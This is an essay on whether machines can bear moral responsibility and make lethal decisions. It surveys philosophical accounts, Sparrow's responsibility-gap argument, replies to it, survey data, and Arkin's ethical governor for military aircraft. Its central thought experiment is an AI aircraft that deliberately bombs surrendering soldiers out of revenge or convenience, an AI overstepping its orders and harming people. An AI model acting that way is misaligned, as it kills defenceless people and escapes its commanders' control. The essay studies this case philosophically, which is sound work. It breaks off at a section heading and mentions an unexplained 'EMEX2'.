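# Can machines that reason morally bear responsibility, and should they make life-or-death decisions?

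## What it means to be responsible and to delegate a decision

Someone is morally responsible for an act when their relation to it makes them a fitting target of praise or blame. Philosophers developed their accounts of moral responsibility with ordinary adult humans in mind, and these accounts generally exclude animals and very young children. Machines that can weigh moral considerations are a newer candidate. Could such a machine be responsible for what it does, and should people let it make life-or-death decisions, even if it makes them well? "Responsible" has several everyday meanings, and an argument about machines can shift between them unnoticed.

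### Cause, duty, liability and blame

Suppose a nurse sets an infusion pump, a machine that feeds a drug into a patient's vein, to deliver two millilitres an hour. A fault makes the pump deliver twenty, and the patient dies.

The nurse helped to cause the death, since the patient would have lived if she had not started the pump. That alone does not make her blameworthy. In his 2024 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, Matthew Talbert describes someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion, but it is doubtful that they deserve blame. The nurse is in the same position if the pump had passed its checks that morning.

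She was also responsible for her patients in the sense that she had a duty to them. She had that duty before anything went wrong, and she may have fulfilled it completely on the day the patient died.

Liability is a legal duty to pay or to undergo punishment. In many countries a court can order the pump's maker to compensate the family for a defect even if the maker's engineers took every reasonable care, so liability can exist without moral fault. Calderonio (2025) notes in *The Start Button Problem* that legal responsibility, especially in civil law, often amounts to an agreed way of settling the case, which can leave the moral question unanswered.

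Moral responsibility depends on facts that are not yet in the story, such as whether an engineer knew about the fault and shipped the pump anyway, or whether the nurse heard an alarm.

### Three kinds of moral responsibility, or one

If she did hear an alarm and silenced it because she wanted to leave on time, she seems blameworthy. Philosophers disagree, though, about what being blameworthy involves.

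In a 1996 article, Gary Watson distinguished attributability from accountability. An act is attributable to a person when it comes from her values and so shows something about her. Silencing the alarm shows that the nurse put her evening ahead of her patient's safety. She is accountable when others are also entitled to demand better conduct of her and to respond adversely when she falls short, for example by reprimanding her or expecting her to make amends. As Talbert explains, Watson kept the two apart because adverse treatment raises questions of fairness that attribution does not. If a harsh upbringing made it overwhelmingly hard for someone to learn respect for a standard, the bad act is still attributable to that person, but it may be fair to temper the blame.

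David Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, added answerability. People are answerable when others can fairly demand their reasons and judge them. For example, someone might ask the nurse, "Why did you silence it?" Her reply may lower people's opinion of her without anyone punishing her.

In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker's paper of the same main title, Angela Smith (2012) argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. Her test is whether it makes sense to ask someone for a justification, which it does not for a person's height, for example. Shoemaker's counterexample was a mother who cannot stop caring for her son, a serial killer, although she judges him worthless. He thought her love reflects on who she is, even if she has no reasons to give for it. Smith doubts that such love is without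 reasons, but admits that such examples will not settle the matter. She puts more weight on how people use words like "coward". They call a man a coward for never visiting his injured friend in hospital, but take it back when they learn that he has severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. The disorder explains his conduct very well, but he is not answerable for that conduct.

Smith also rejects a separate category of accountability. In a variation on another of Shoemaker's cases, a husband gives his wife carnations every anniversary, though she dislikes them. She may be quietly disappointed or finally lose her temper with him. He has done the same thing either way, so Smith sees no reason to say that her reaction changes the kind of responsibility he bears.

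On Smith's view, a machine that cannot answer for its reasons bears no moral responsibility, however much its behaviour reveals about how it works. Shoemaker's view leaves room for cruel acts to be attributable to a machine even if it cannot answer for them.

### Control, knowledge and responsiveness to reasons

Most theorists accept at least two conditions for being responsible, according to *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility* (Chandra Sripada, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2025). The agent must have the right sort of control over the act, which force or coercion can remove. She must also know certain things, such as what she is doing and the moral reasons that bear on it.

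Ignorance excuses an agent only if the agent is not to blame for it. Sripada compares two doctors who each give a patient the wrong type of blood. The first skipped checking the chart to get to a golf course on time. The second checked it, but the laboratory had made a rare error. Neither knew the blood was wrong, but only the second doctor has an excuse. Similarly, a nurse who did not know that her pump was faulty has an excuse only if she did the morning check.

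John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave the most influential account of control in a 1998 book. They tie control to reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons for and against an act and to act differently when those reasons change. A hypnotised person lacks this capacity because they would do the same thing whatever reasons there were. Fischer and Ravizza look for it in the process that produced the act, because of a puzzle Harry Frankfurt posed in 1969. Jones is considering some action. Black wants him to perform it and will interfere with his deliberation if he shows signs of refusing. Jones performs it for his own reasons, and Black never steps in. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, this is because the act came from his ordinary way of deliberating, which could have responded to reasons against the act even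 though Black stood ready to override it.

They accept imperfect responsiveness, provided that the process picks up reasons in an intelligible pattern and that some of those reasons are moral. A pump that stops when its tube is blocked reacts to a single physical fact. A machine that stopped because the patient had withdrawn consent, and that treated comparable refusals alike, would come closer to meeting this standard.

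Control and knowledge may not be enough for responsibility. Sripada considers a program that has learned to play the Atari game Space Invaders. The program adjusts its moves to the situation and has information about which moves are available and which are likely to work, so on the face of it, it might have both control and knowledge. Yet nobody thinks it deserves moral praise for saving the Earth's cities. Sripada lists what it might lack: projects that run over years, a grasp of moral reasons, consciousness, and control over its own aims. On the strictest reading, control over its own aims would require an agent to have chosen its current values on the basis of earlier values, which it must also have chosen, and so on without end. No human being could do this either, so this requirement cannot be what separates people from machines.

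Philosophers also disagree about whether humans must be able to grasp moral reasons to be responsible for their actions. Susan Wolf imagines JoJo, a dictator's son whose upbringing has made him as sadistic as his father. JoJo does what he wants and is content with who he is. Wolf argues that blaming him may still be unfair, because he cannot see that what he does is wrong. Others reply that his contempt for his victims is enough to justify blaming him.

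### Resentment and the expectation of an answer

In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), P. F. Strawson argued that holding people responsible consists largely in having certain attitudes towards them, such as resentment and gratitude. These "reactive attitudes" are responses to the good or ill will that people show one another. The dead patient's family may be furious with the nurse at first. Their anger should soften if they learn that the pump failed without warning, and harden if they learn that she silenced the alarm, even though the death is the same in both cases.

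Strawson held that resentment carries a demand for proper regard, and he described two ways a person can escape resentment, which Watson later named excuses and exemptions. A nurse misled by a false reading has an excuse, because she did not disregard her patient, and people may still demand care from her. A delirious patient who pulls out a neighbour's drip is exempt, because nobody can reasonably demand proper regard from him at the time. People take what Strawson called the objective attitude towards exempt agents, and see them as people "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". Hospital staff take much the same attitude to the pump when they send it back for repair.

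Watson and R. Jay Wallace argued that a demand has a point only if its target can understand it. Wallace concluded, in a passage that Talbert quotes, that it is reasonable to hold someone accountable only if they could take part in an exchange of "criticism and justification".

One objection to Strawson is stronger when applied to machines. If being responsible only meant being the object of attitudes such as resentment, a society could make its robots responsible by resenting them. Fischer and Ravizza raised the general worry that a community's practices of blame would be beyond criticism just because they were its practices. Wallace answers that these practices include a commitment to fairness. We can therefore ask whether it is fair to resent a particular robot, which leads back to whether the robot could have understood and done what was demanded of it.

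On an older view, machines could count as responsible much more easily. Moritz Schlick in 1930 and J. J. C. Smart in 1961 treated praise and blame as ways of influencing future conduct, and considered an agent responsible if praise and blame could influence its conduct. On a generous reading, any program that learns from rewards would be responsible. Wallace objected that this view leaves out the attitude involved in blame, which is directed at a past wrong and whoever did it.

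### Moor's four kinds of machine agent

James Moor, in his 2009 article *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, sorted machines into four classes by how much ethics is involved in how they work.

- **Ethical impact agents** have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's example is a digital watch that helps its owner to keep appointments.
- **Implicit ethical agents** have ethical considerations, usually about safety or security, built into their design. A cash machine checks the balance and pays out the right amount.
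- **Explicit ethical agents** can identify ethical information in a variety of situations and work out what to do, including when principles conflict. Moor took his example from fiction: Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before they act.
- **Full ethical agents** also make ethical judgements, and have consciousness, intentionality (thoughts that are about things) and free will besides. Normal adult humans are the standard example.

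The pump on the ward is an ethical impact agent. With a built-in maximum dose, it would be an implicit ethical agent. If it could weigh a patient's pain against the risk of an overdose and reach a defensible view, it would be an explicit one. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allows that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, objects to the whole scale and argues that the weaker "agents" are not agents.

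The distinction between explicit and full agents is important for responsibility. Moor thinks that a machine could make good ethical decisions without consciousness or free will, much as a chess program makes good moves without them, but he does not conclude that anyone should blame it. If an explicit agent malfunctions, he proposes to treat it as the cause of the harm and repair it, which is again Strawson's objective attitude. A machine might therefore reason morally without being morally responsible, depending on which of the conditions above one accepts.

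### Using a tool and delegating a choice

To delegate a decision is to hand over the choice itself, so that the delegate, not the delegator, decides what is done. When a nurse sets an infusion pump to two millilitres an hour, she makes the decision and the pump carries it out. But if the hospital installs a pump with a learned control program, and she tells it only to keep the patient comfortable and safe, she has delegated the choice of dose, because no human being has decided how much the patient gets at three in the morning.

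A machine that runs unattended is not necessarily a delegate. A pump that halves its rate whenever blood pressure falls below a set level can run all night unattended, but somebody chose that rule and could have said beforehand what the pump would do at any reading. In some intermediate cases, people chose the rule but could not realistically have foreseen what it would produce.

Calderonio describes an automated car factory that needs a human only to press the start button. On a normal run the robots build the car in the blueprint. On another run a part is missing, and the robots make a substitute from other parts, so that the finished car differs from the design. Calderonio thinks it may be too much to put the whole outcome on the person at the button, who could neither foresee nor control it. He also denies that the robots decided anything, since they were executing a program that made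 them adaptable from the start. Even if he is right about the robots, nobody chose the substitute part, and for delegation that is what counts. (When a machine of this sort does harm that seems to call for blame, and nobody can fairly bear it, philosophers speak of a responsibility gap.)

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) starts from management theorist Peter Drucker's account of delegation, in which a manager sets goals and limits beforehand, stays out of the work, and assesses the result. This arrangement has two safeguards, shared professional training and conversation, in which the manager can ask whether the subordinate sees why something matters. Baum and colleagues argue that neither is reliably available with an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out many steps by itself. Their example is a research leader whose agent handles dozens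 of messages an hour. If she approved every reply, she would no longer be delegating. They propose that she set out in advance her rules, her values and the conditions under which the agent must hand a matter back to her, then revise them after inspecting what it did. She remains answerable to others for the outcome even if she is not at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions.

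### Why the two questions are independent

Moor observes that judging a decision-maker's competence is only part of deciding whether to use it. Someone could reasonably prefer to choose her own next meal even if a robot were perfectly able to choose it for her. Responsibility, too, is only part of that decision. A surgeon is as responsible an agent as anyone, but may not decide to amputate when a patient who is able to decide has refused, and the same limit would apply to a machine that met every condition for responsibility.

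A decision can also be delegated to something that bears no responsibility. A hospital with one dose of a drug and two equally sick patients may draw lots. The draw settles who gets treatment, but nobody thinks it is responsible for anything. The staff are responsible for choosing to draw lots, and many people would think the procedure fair. Moor's own example of a useful robot is a machine of this type, without full agency, that distributes aid after a disaster such as Hurricane Katrina, where he judged the human effort dangerously incompetent.

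| | Delegation is permissible | Delegation is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The machine qualifies as responsible** | It chooses a treatment for a patient who has asked it to decide | It chooses surgery for a patient who is able to decide and has refused |
| **The machine does not qualify** | It distributes disaster aid under rules that officials set and answer for | It decides whose life support ends, and nobody can give the reasons |

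People may disagree about which of the four boxes a particular case belongs in, but all four are logically consistent. Someone who holds that machines must not make lethal decisions *because* they cannot be responsible therefore also assumes that whoever makes such a decision must be able to answer for it personally. An opponent can reply that it is enough for a human behind the machine to answer for it.

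## Who could be blamed when a robot kills surrendering soldiers

Robert Sparrow's much-debated *Killer Robots* (2007) argues that sometimes no human can fairly be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does (a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action). Sparrow imagines an aircraft flown by an artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made it clear that they want to surrender. The aircraft does this deliberately, perhaps to avoid having to guard prisoners or in revenge for robots that the enemy destroyed, and not because it malfunctioned or misread its orders. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when the pilot is a machine.

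His aircraft is more advanced than a missile that guides itself to a target a person chose. It learns from experience, and it forms and revises something like beliefs, desires and values, so its programming influences its choices but does not fully determine them.

### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow thinks that *jus in bello*, the part of just war theory about how a war may be fought, requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in a war. If nobody is, he writes, we treat our enemies like vermin. Their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for their deaths and what that person's reasons were. In practice, courts also could not prosecute war crimes for which nobody was responsible.

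Sparrow accepts that an occasional accident may be nobody's fault, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible for the harm they cause. He thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

1. It is wrong to use a weapon in war if there is typically nobody whom we could justly hold responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. Programmers who were not negligent are not responsible for an autonomous weapon's choices, because they could neither predict nor control them.
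3. The commanding officer is not responsible for those choices, because the officer's orders did not determine them.
4. The weapon is not responsible for them, because nobody can punish it.
5. There is no other candidate.
6. Therefore it is wrong to use such weapons in war.

If the programmers warned the buyers that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, whoever deploys it takes on that risk. Sparrow puts more weight on an autonomous system's ability to make choices its programmers did not expect. He compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do once they have left their care.

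Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they already do when artillery shells land off target. Sparrow accepts the comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But an autonomous weapon is supposed to choose its own targets, and to do so more reliably than a shell hits its target. Sparrow argues that if it really does choose, the officer would be blamed for a decision they did not make. We could still insist on blaming someone for the sake of the dead, but that would be unfair to the officer.

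Requiring a human to approve every attack would avoid the problem for a while. Sparrow expects armies to drop this requirement, because air combat is becoming too fast for human decisions and an enemy can jam the radio link to the operator. Human approval may also be little safeguard, since a fighter pilot who fires at an icon that a computer has marked as hostile is relying on the computer to have identified the target correctly.

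### Punishment and suffering

Sparrow argues that the machine itself can't be held responsible. He thinks a responsible agent is one that can fittingly be blamed or praised, and therefore punished or rewarded, so it must at least be possible to imagine punishing it. An army could lock up a robot, destroy it, or dock its wages if it earned any. But Sparrow assumes that punishment has to make the offender suffer, and he finds it hard to imagine a machine suffering from any of these measures.

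The suffering must also be of a kind that moves us. A victim's relative who asked whether the robot had been punished enough would not be satisfied to hear that its gears needed oil or that it could no longer play chess online. Sparrow suggests a test. Suppose we punish the robot and then discover that a different aircraft dropped the bomb. If we had really punished it, we should feel that we had seriously wronged it and owed it compensation. A robot that passed this test could be responsible for a war crime. But it would also be a moral person, whose death in battle would matter as much as a human soldier's, so sending it to fight would defeat the purpose of building it, which was to spare soldiers.

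Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to fall short of this for the foreseeable future, leaving them in the same position as child soldiers. Children make real decisions in battle, so their commanders do not fully control them, but they do not understand enough to be responsible for what they do. Yet children can suffer, so by Sparrow's own account the capacity to suffer is not enough for responsibility. An offender must also be able to understand how the punishment is connected to the crime.

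It is doubtful whether suffering is even necessary. If Angela Smith is right that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility, what matters is whether it makes sense to demand a justification from the aircraft. In Sparrow's story it had reasons for dropping the bomb. If it could also understand the demand, and defend those reasons or give them up, it would be answerable even if nothing could hurt it. Sparrow's fourth premise is therefore convincing only to someone who already thinks that being responsible includes being punishable. (Whether any machine could meet the other conditions, such as grasping moral reasons, is a separate matter.)

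### Matthias and the general form of the argument

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which is mainly about civilian machines. He begins with the usual division of responsibility between a product's maker and its user. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. An operating manual divides responsibility in the same way for a complicated machine, because it describes what the machine will do and so gives the operator control over it.

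A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory does not fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns on its own to save battery power by galloping, and then runs into a small child. The manufacturer could not have removed the problem by testing more carefully, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. A human cannot always check the results either. Matthias describes a program that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images, which is needed precisely where there is no experienced pathologist to check each diagnosis.

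Sparrow concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons. Matthias thinks society will not give up learning machines and will have to find some moral and legal way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

Some of Matthias's examples are weaker than others. In one, a lift that learns from traffic in its building strands an executive on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. Perhaps nobody is to blame, but the same is true of many ordinary accidents, and Matthias says that society shares the cost when a remotely controlled vehicle falls into a hole on Mars in a sandstorm. The absence of blame is disturbing only when the harm seems to call for blame. Sparrow's example is stronger because the aircraft kills the soldiers deliberately.

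Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, extract what they call the Root Argument, which applies to weapons and robot dogs alike:

1. Autonomous systems that learn cannot be morally responsible for what they do.
2. In some situations, no programmer, user or owner can justly be held responsible for it either.
3. Therefore such systems can do harm for which nobody can justly be held responsible.

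The Root Argument concludes that there is a responsibility gap, and Sparrow needs his additional premise about just war to get from that gap to a ban. His critics have attacked that premise and both premises of the Root Argument.

### Commanders who knowingly take a risk

Most replies dispute the claim that no human is responsible. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a handbook on AI, compares the commander to a driver with epilepsy who knows she might have a seizure but drives anyway, has one, and seriously injures a cyclist. She had no control over the car during the seizure, but she is still responsible because she knowingly took the risk. Similarly, a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon does not know whom it will kill, but does know, or should know, that it might kill the wrong people. The chapter concedes that there may still be a gap in responsibility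 if the harm was unforeseeable.

This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can be responsible for what they do not control at the time. But the driver's responsibility depends on how reasonable it was to drive. Suppose medication had prevented her seizures for ten years and her doctor had told her she could drive. Few people would then blame her for the accident, even though she knew a small risk remained. A commander might be in the same position if years of testing had shown that the aircraft attacked the wrong people less often than human pilots.

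The commander may also deserve less blame than the killings seem to call for. The driver was reckless, but she did not run the cyclist down on purpose. The commander, too, may be guilty only of recklessness, whereas the bombing in Sparrow's example was a deliberate massacre. John Danaher (2016) argues in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* that even when the people who build robots deserve some blame, it may be too little to match the gravity of the harm, and that large teams divide it further. The comparison with the driver therefore shows who is to blame when someone took an unreasonable risk, but that person may deserve too little blame for the wrong that was done.

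In *The Soldier's Share*, Kevin Schieman denies that there is a shortfall. He argues that an autonomous weapon is a sophisticated tool, and that armies already know how to assign blame for using tools. His example is Captor, a US Navy mine of the late 1970s that released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a Soviet submarine. Captor could make mistakes, so commanders had to place it where it was unlikely to sink civilian ships. By the same reasoning, commanders are responsible for keeping a weapon with poor moral judgement out of situations that require good judgement.

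Schieman relies on the doctrine of command responsibility, under which commanders can be guilty because of what they should have known about their subordinates. He illustrates it with the case of Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who took part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl and the murder of her family. Green had told a psychiatrist and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, but his superiors left him on duty. Schieman argues that they would have been negligent even if Green had never killed anyone.

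The example also helps Sparrow. Green's superiors were to blame for leaving him armed, and Green was to blame for the murders. If a machine had done the killing, the superiors would have been just as negligent, but nobody would have borne Green's share of the blame. Schieman can reply that a machine has no share, since we don't assign part of the blame to a badly aimed bomb when it hits a house. The disagreement is about whether a weapon that chooses its victims for reasons of its own is more like a bomb or more like Green. Captor, which responded to a sound, was clearly like a bomb, but Sparrow's aircraft, as he describes it, is not.

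Schieman also considers Sparrow's complaint that it is unfair to blame commanders for choices they did not make, and answers "so much the worse for fairness." A legal system might take that attitude, but that does not show that the commander deserves blame. If he should have known better, he is already to blame and there is no responsibility gap to fill. Punishing a commander who could not have known does not make him blameworthy, and existing doctrine may not allow it. In *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, Danaher (2017) discusses work by the legal scholar Neha Jain and notes that command responsibility presupposes crimes the commander could have known about, which is difficult to establish for a machine that adapts unpredictably.

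### Accepting blame in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, accept that the programmers are not to blame for the bombing and that the machine cannot be blamed. They agree that it would be unfair simply to pick an officer afterwards. They propose asking a president or general to sign what they call a "blank check" beforehand, accepting blame and punishment for whatever the robots do, as a condition of holding the office. They compare this to a ship's captain, who accepts blame for the conduct of the officers on board even when nothing the captain did led to it.

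The paper acknowledges that its proposal resembles scapegoating, but argues that consent makes it fair. The person who signs gets the prestige of high office in return, and perhaps the credit if the robots behave well. The proposal should also make leaders more cautious. If nobody is willing to sign, the robots are not deployed.

An obvious objection is that you cannot become blameworthy for an act just by agreeing to be. Champagne and Tonkens reply that this assumes moral responsibility requires a causal connection to the act, an assumption we could drop. But it is hard to drop. Suppose a mother promises to pay for anything her adult son breaks. If he smashes a shop window, she owes the shopkeeper money, and she may deserve blame if she breaks her promise, but she is not guilty of smashing the window. Likewise, the general who signs owes something to the victims' families and has agreed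 to be punished, but her signature does not make her a murderer. If she was careless, she deserves blame for that, as the reckless driver does, and she would deserve it even if she had signed nothing.

The blank check therefore assigns someone to bear the consequences without removing the gap in blame. It may still be worth having. Sparrow wanted the relatives to learn who was responsible and what their reasons were, and the general can at least be made to explain why she sent the aircraft, though she may not be able to explain why it bombed those soldiers.

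### A robot that could deserve blame

In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, Zac Cogley challenges the assumption that the machine cannot be responsible. He argues that a robot that has to tell soldiers from civilians will make mistakes and need some way to learn from them. Humans learn partly by feeling guilty when others criticize them. Cogley thinks engineers could give robots "machine guilt", which would not have to be painful. This state would represent an act as wrong, represent how serious the wrong was, and cause the robot to revise its view of similar acts.

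Cogley says one purpose of blame is to judge an act wrong, and another is to get the wrongdoer to admit it. A robot that could act wrongly, recognise criticism, acknowledge its fault and change would be a suitable target for both kinds of blame, at least within the tasks it had been trained for. He admits that we might not be able to punish it in the strict sense, if punishment has to hurt. But we could disable or destroy it in a way that expressed condemnation, which he calls "punishment*". This could achieve most of what people say punishment is for, such as teaching the offender and restoring trust. It would lack only the satisfaction of making the offender suffer, which Cogley thinks we should be suspicious of anyway.

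He also responds to Sparrow's worry that a punishable robot would be as precious as a human soldier. A robot that felt no pain and had few aims of its own would have little or no moral status, so an army could risk it in battle.

If Cogley is right, such a robot would remove the gap completely, because the robot itself would deserve the blame. No other reply does this when every human involved took proper care. But it is unclear whether machine guilt would amount to understanding. An email filter also changes its behaviour when users correct its mistakes, and nobody thinks it feels guilty. Cogley's robot would need to change because it had recognised a moral reason, for example that the soldiers were defenceless. A robot that had only learned to sort people into those it may attack and those it may not might not be able to recognise this. Cogley says that the machines he describes are a long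 way off.

### Accepting the gap

One can also accept that there are responsibility gaps but deny that they make autonomous weapons wrong. Cogley discusses two attempts to argue this. In one, Stephen Kershnar points out that a dying woman may use force to defend other people, even though nobody will be able to hold her to account if she makes a mistake. Cogley replies that she could still deserve blame after her death, whereas in Sparrow's example nobody deserves it.

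Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare autonomous weapons to bridges. If engineers rightly built a bridge to survive the worst rain in 500 years, and it collapses in the worst rain in 1,000 years, nobody is to blame and building it was not wrong. They would allow autonomous weapons that put non-combatants at less risk than all-human armies do, provided the risk is as low as technology can make it. Cogley objects that the same reasoning would apply to a battalion of unusually well-trained soldiers. If one of them committed a war crime, we would still want to know whether he deserved punishment, however good the battalion's record was. So the comparison with bridges works well if the aircraft failed to see the white flags, but less well if it saw them and attacked anyway.

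*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* examines what we would lose if there were a responsibility gap. One purpose of holding people responsible is to prevent the same thing from happening again, and having a technician repair the system may be enough for that. Another is to affirm that the victim mattered, which a funeral can also do. The chapter concludes only that these two purposes are not enough to make a gap a moral tragedy, and leaves open whether a gap could still be a problem.

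The point about prevention is persuasive, but the one about funerals is weaker. A soldier who dies of pneumonia also gets a funeral, which shows that his life had value but not that anyone wronged him. A public inquiry would come closer to what Sparrow thinks the relatives are owed. It could establish why the aircraft attacked and state officially that the attack was wrong, even if it found nobody to blame.

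### The retribution gap

Danaher asks what people will want after a robot does harm, whether or not they are right to want it. He argues that when something causes serious harm, people look for a culprit who deserves to suffer for it. He expects robots to cause more harm as they take over more activities, and often neither the robots nor their makers will deserve punishment for it. People will therefore want retribution but find no suitable target, which Danaher calls a retribution gap.

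He distinguishes this from a gap in compensation, which he thinks is easier to close. An insurance fund can pay an injured pedestrian's hospital bills, but it cannot deserve punishment. Unlike Sparrow, he is writing about everyday robots and does not argue against using them.

Danaher bases his claim about what people want on psychological research, especially by Carlsmith and Darley, who found that people tend to punish in proportion to wrongdoing and blameworthiness, even when they say they favour deterrence. Kneer and Christen consider the wider evidence mixed. Danaher also anticipates the objection that a believer in retribution has nothing to complain about here, since nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. He agrees, but fears that frustrated people will punish someone who does not deserve it. As Kneer and Christen explain, he also thinks the law could lose public trust if it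 kept refusing to punish anyone.

People might instead be content to punish the robot. Danaher recalls a scene from the television comedy *Fawlty Towers* in which Basil Fawlty thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. Danaher doubts that punishing robots would be a good solution, because people would be fooling themselves into thinking they had found a culprit. Companies might even design robots to attract blame that the companies deserved.

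### Whom people blame for the bombing

Sparrow wrote that we "typically baulk" at the idea of a morally responsible machine. Kneer and Christen tested this with a version of his example. The 307 people in their final sample, from the United States, Japan and Germany, read about a general who sends an aircraft to attack a factory. The pilot, who was an experienced human in one version and an AI system in the other, bombs surrendering soldiers instead. Participants then rated how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were, on scales from 1 to 7.

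Participants considered the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held the human pilot more responsible than the AI, but on average they rated the AI's moral responsibility significantly above the midpoint of the scale. The American and German averages were each significantly above the midpoint too, while the Japanese average was not clearly different from it. Participants blamed the general more for sending the AI than for sending the human. The table gives the size of these differences in standard deviations, where 0.8 or more usually counts as large.

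| Difference in moral responsibility | All | US | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pilot rated above AI pilot | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| General rated higher when the pilot was an AI | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

When the researchers averaged the ratings of pilot and general, it made no significant difference whether the pilot was human. People seem to have moved some of the blame from the pilot to the general. (Kneer and Christen's conclusion describes the general as partly excused when he works with an AI, but their ratings show the opposite. He was, however, still less responsible in participants' eyes than a human pilot who dropped the bomb.)

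These results count against Sparrow's prediction about what people find absurd, but not against his view of who deserves blame. They are weaker evidence for a retribution gap, because the survey covered responsibility but not whether anyone should be punished. A person can think EMEX2 was responsible and still see no point in punishing it.

Other evidence has the same limitation. Cogley describes a 2012 experiment by Peter Kahn and colleagues in which a robot called Robovie judged a game and wrongly told participants that they had lost. Of the participants, 65% held Robovie accountable to some degree. None held a vending machine accountable, while most considered a human fully accountable. Cogley also cites research in which people who saw something as able to think and act tended to believe it deserved punishment for wrongdoing. His conclusion that people will probably want to punish sophisticated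 robots is a prediction from this evidence.

Kneer and Christen mention an experiment in which Feier and colleagues (2022) found that superiors could escape punishment more easily by delegating a task to a machine than to another person.

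## Attempts to build a machine that judges right and wrong

Sparrow's aircraft and Cogley's robot with machine guilt are thought experiments, but engineers have built working programs that sort acts into right and wrong. One program, from 2009, contains rules from the laws of war and can block a robot's attack. Another, Delphi, learned from a large collection of people's moral verdicts and went online in 2021. General language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now answer moral questions too, although nobody built them specifically for that.

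### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that military robots could one day treat civilians more humanely than soldiers do. His laboratory designed a component called the ethical governor, which he named after the device that kept James Watt's steam engine running within safe limits. The governor sits between the part of a robot that chooses an action and the parts that carry it out. When the robot proposes to attack a target, the governor can block the attack or change the weapon and the aim, but it does not look for targets itself.

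The laboratory built a prototype for a simulated unmanned aircraft. It works in six steps:

1. The aircraft's control system proposes an action, such as bombing a convoy.
2. The governor turns data from the sensors and the mission plan into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark".
3. It checks these statements against a list of prohibitions. Some come from the laws of war and others from the mission's rules of engagement, which are a force's orders about when it may fire. If a single prohibition applies, the aircraft may not fire.
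4. It looks for an obligation to attack in the rules of engagement. If there is none, the aircraft may not fire either.
5. It estimates the harm. Starting with the most effective weapon, it searches for the release point that would do the least damage to people and buildings. If the damage would still be too great, it tries a less effective weapon.
6. If it finds an acceptable combination, it permits the attack. Otherwise it suppresses the attack, reports which rule stood in the way, and lets the aircraft continue its mission.

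If P₁ to Pₙ are the prohibitions and O₁ to Oₘ the obligations, an attack gets past the third and fourth steps only if

(not P₁ and … and not Pₙ) and (O₁ or … or Oₘ).

One prohibition therefore outweighs any number of obligations, and the aircraft holds its fire unless it has a positive instruction to attack.

In one demonstration, the aircraft finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition covers the convoy, and the rules of engagement require an attack on enemy convoys, so the governor moves on to the choice of weapon. In the prototype's made-up statistics, a 500-pound guided bomb has a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy, compared with 20% for a missile and 2% for a chain gun. The governor rejects one release point because the bomb would damage the hospital, and it rejects any point from which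 the bomb would damage the apartment building. It eventually permits the attack from a point that spares both buildings, though the people in the taxi may die.

The governor can accept the risk to the taxi because its programmers had already filled in a table that ranks targets from 1 to 5 by military importance. The table allows no collateral damage for a target of rank 1, a little for rank 2, and a great deal for rank 5. The hardest moral question in the example is whether destroying a convoy is worth a taxi driver's life, and the governor looks up the answer in this table. In this respect it is like the infusion pump that halves its rate at a set blood pressure.

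If soldiers surrender, as in Sparrow's example, the program also reclassifies them as non-combatants and notifies friendly forces to take them prisoner. A working governor would have stopped Sparrow's aircraft, provided that its sensors recognised the surrender, which Arkin's design assumes they will eventually be able to do. Each identification has a level of certainty, and the aircraft may not attack if that level is below a threshold set for the mission. But Arkin lists telling combatants from non-combatants among the "daunting problems" still to solve.

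Under this design, the program runs only while a person has authorised lethal force and assumed responsibility for it. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that military lawyers would also receive a message to review afterwards, which he hoped would discourage soldiers from making illegal attacks. He did not know whether the US Defense Department intended to use the system.

### Calm robots and angry soldiers

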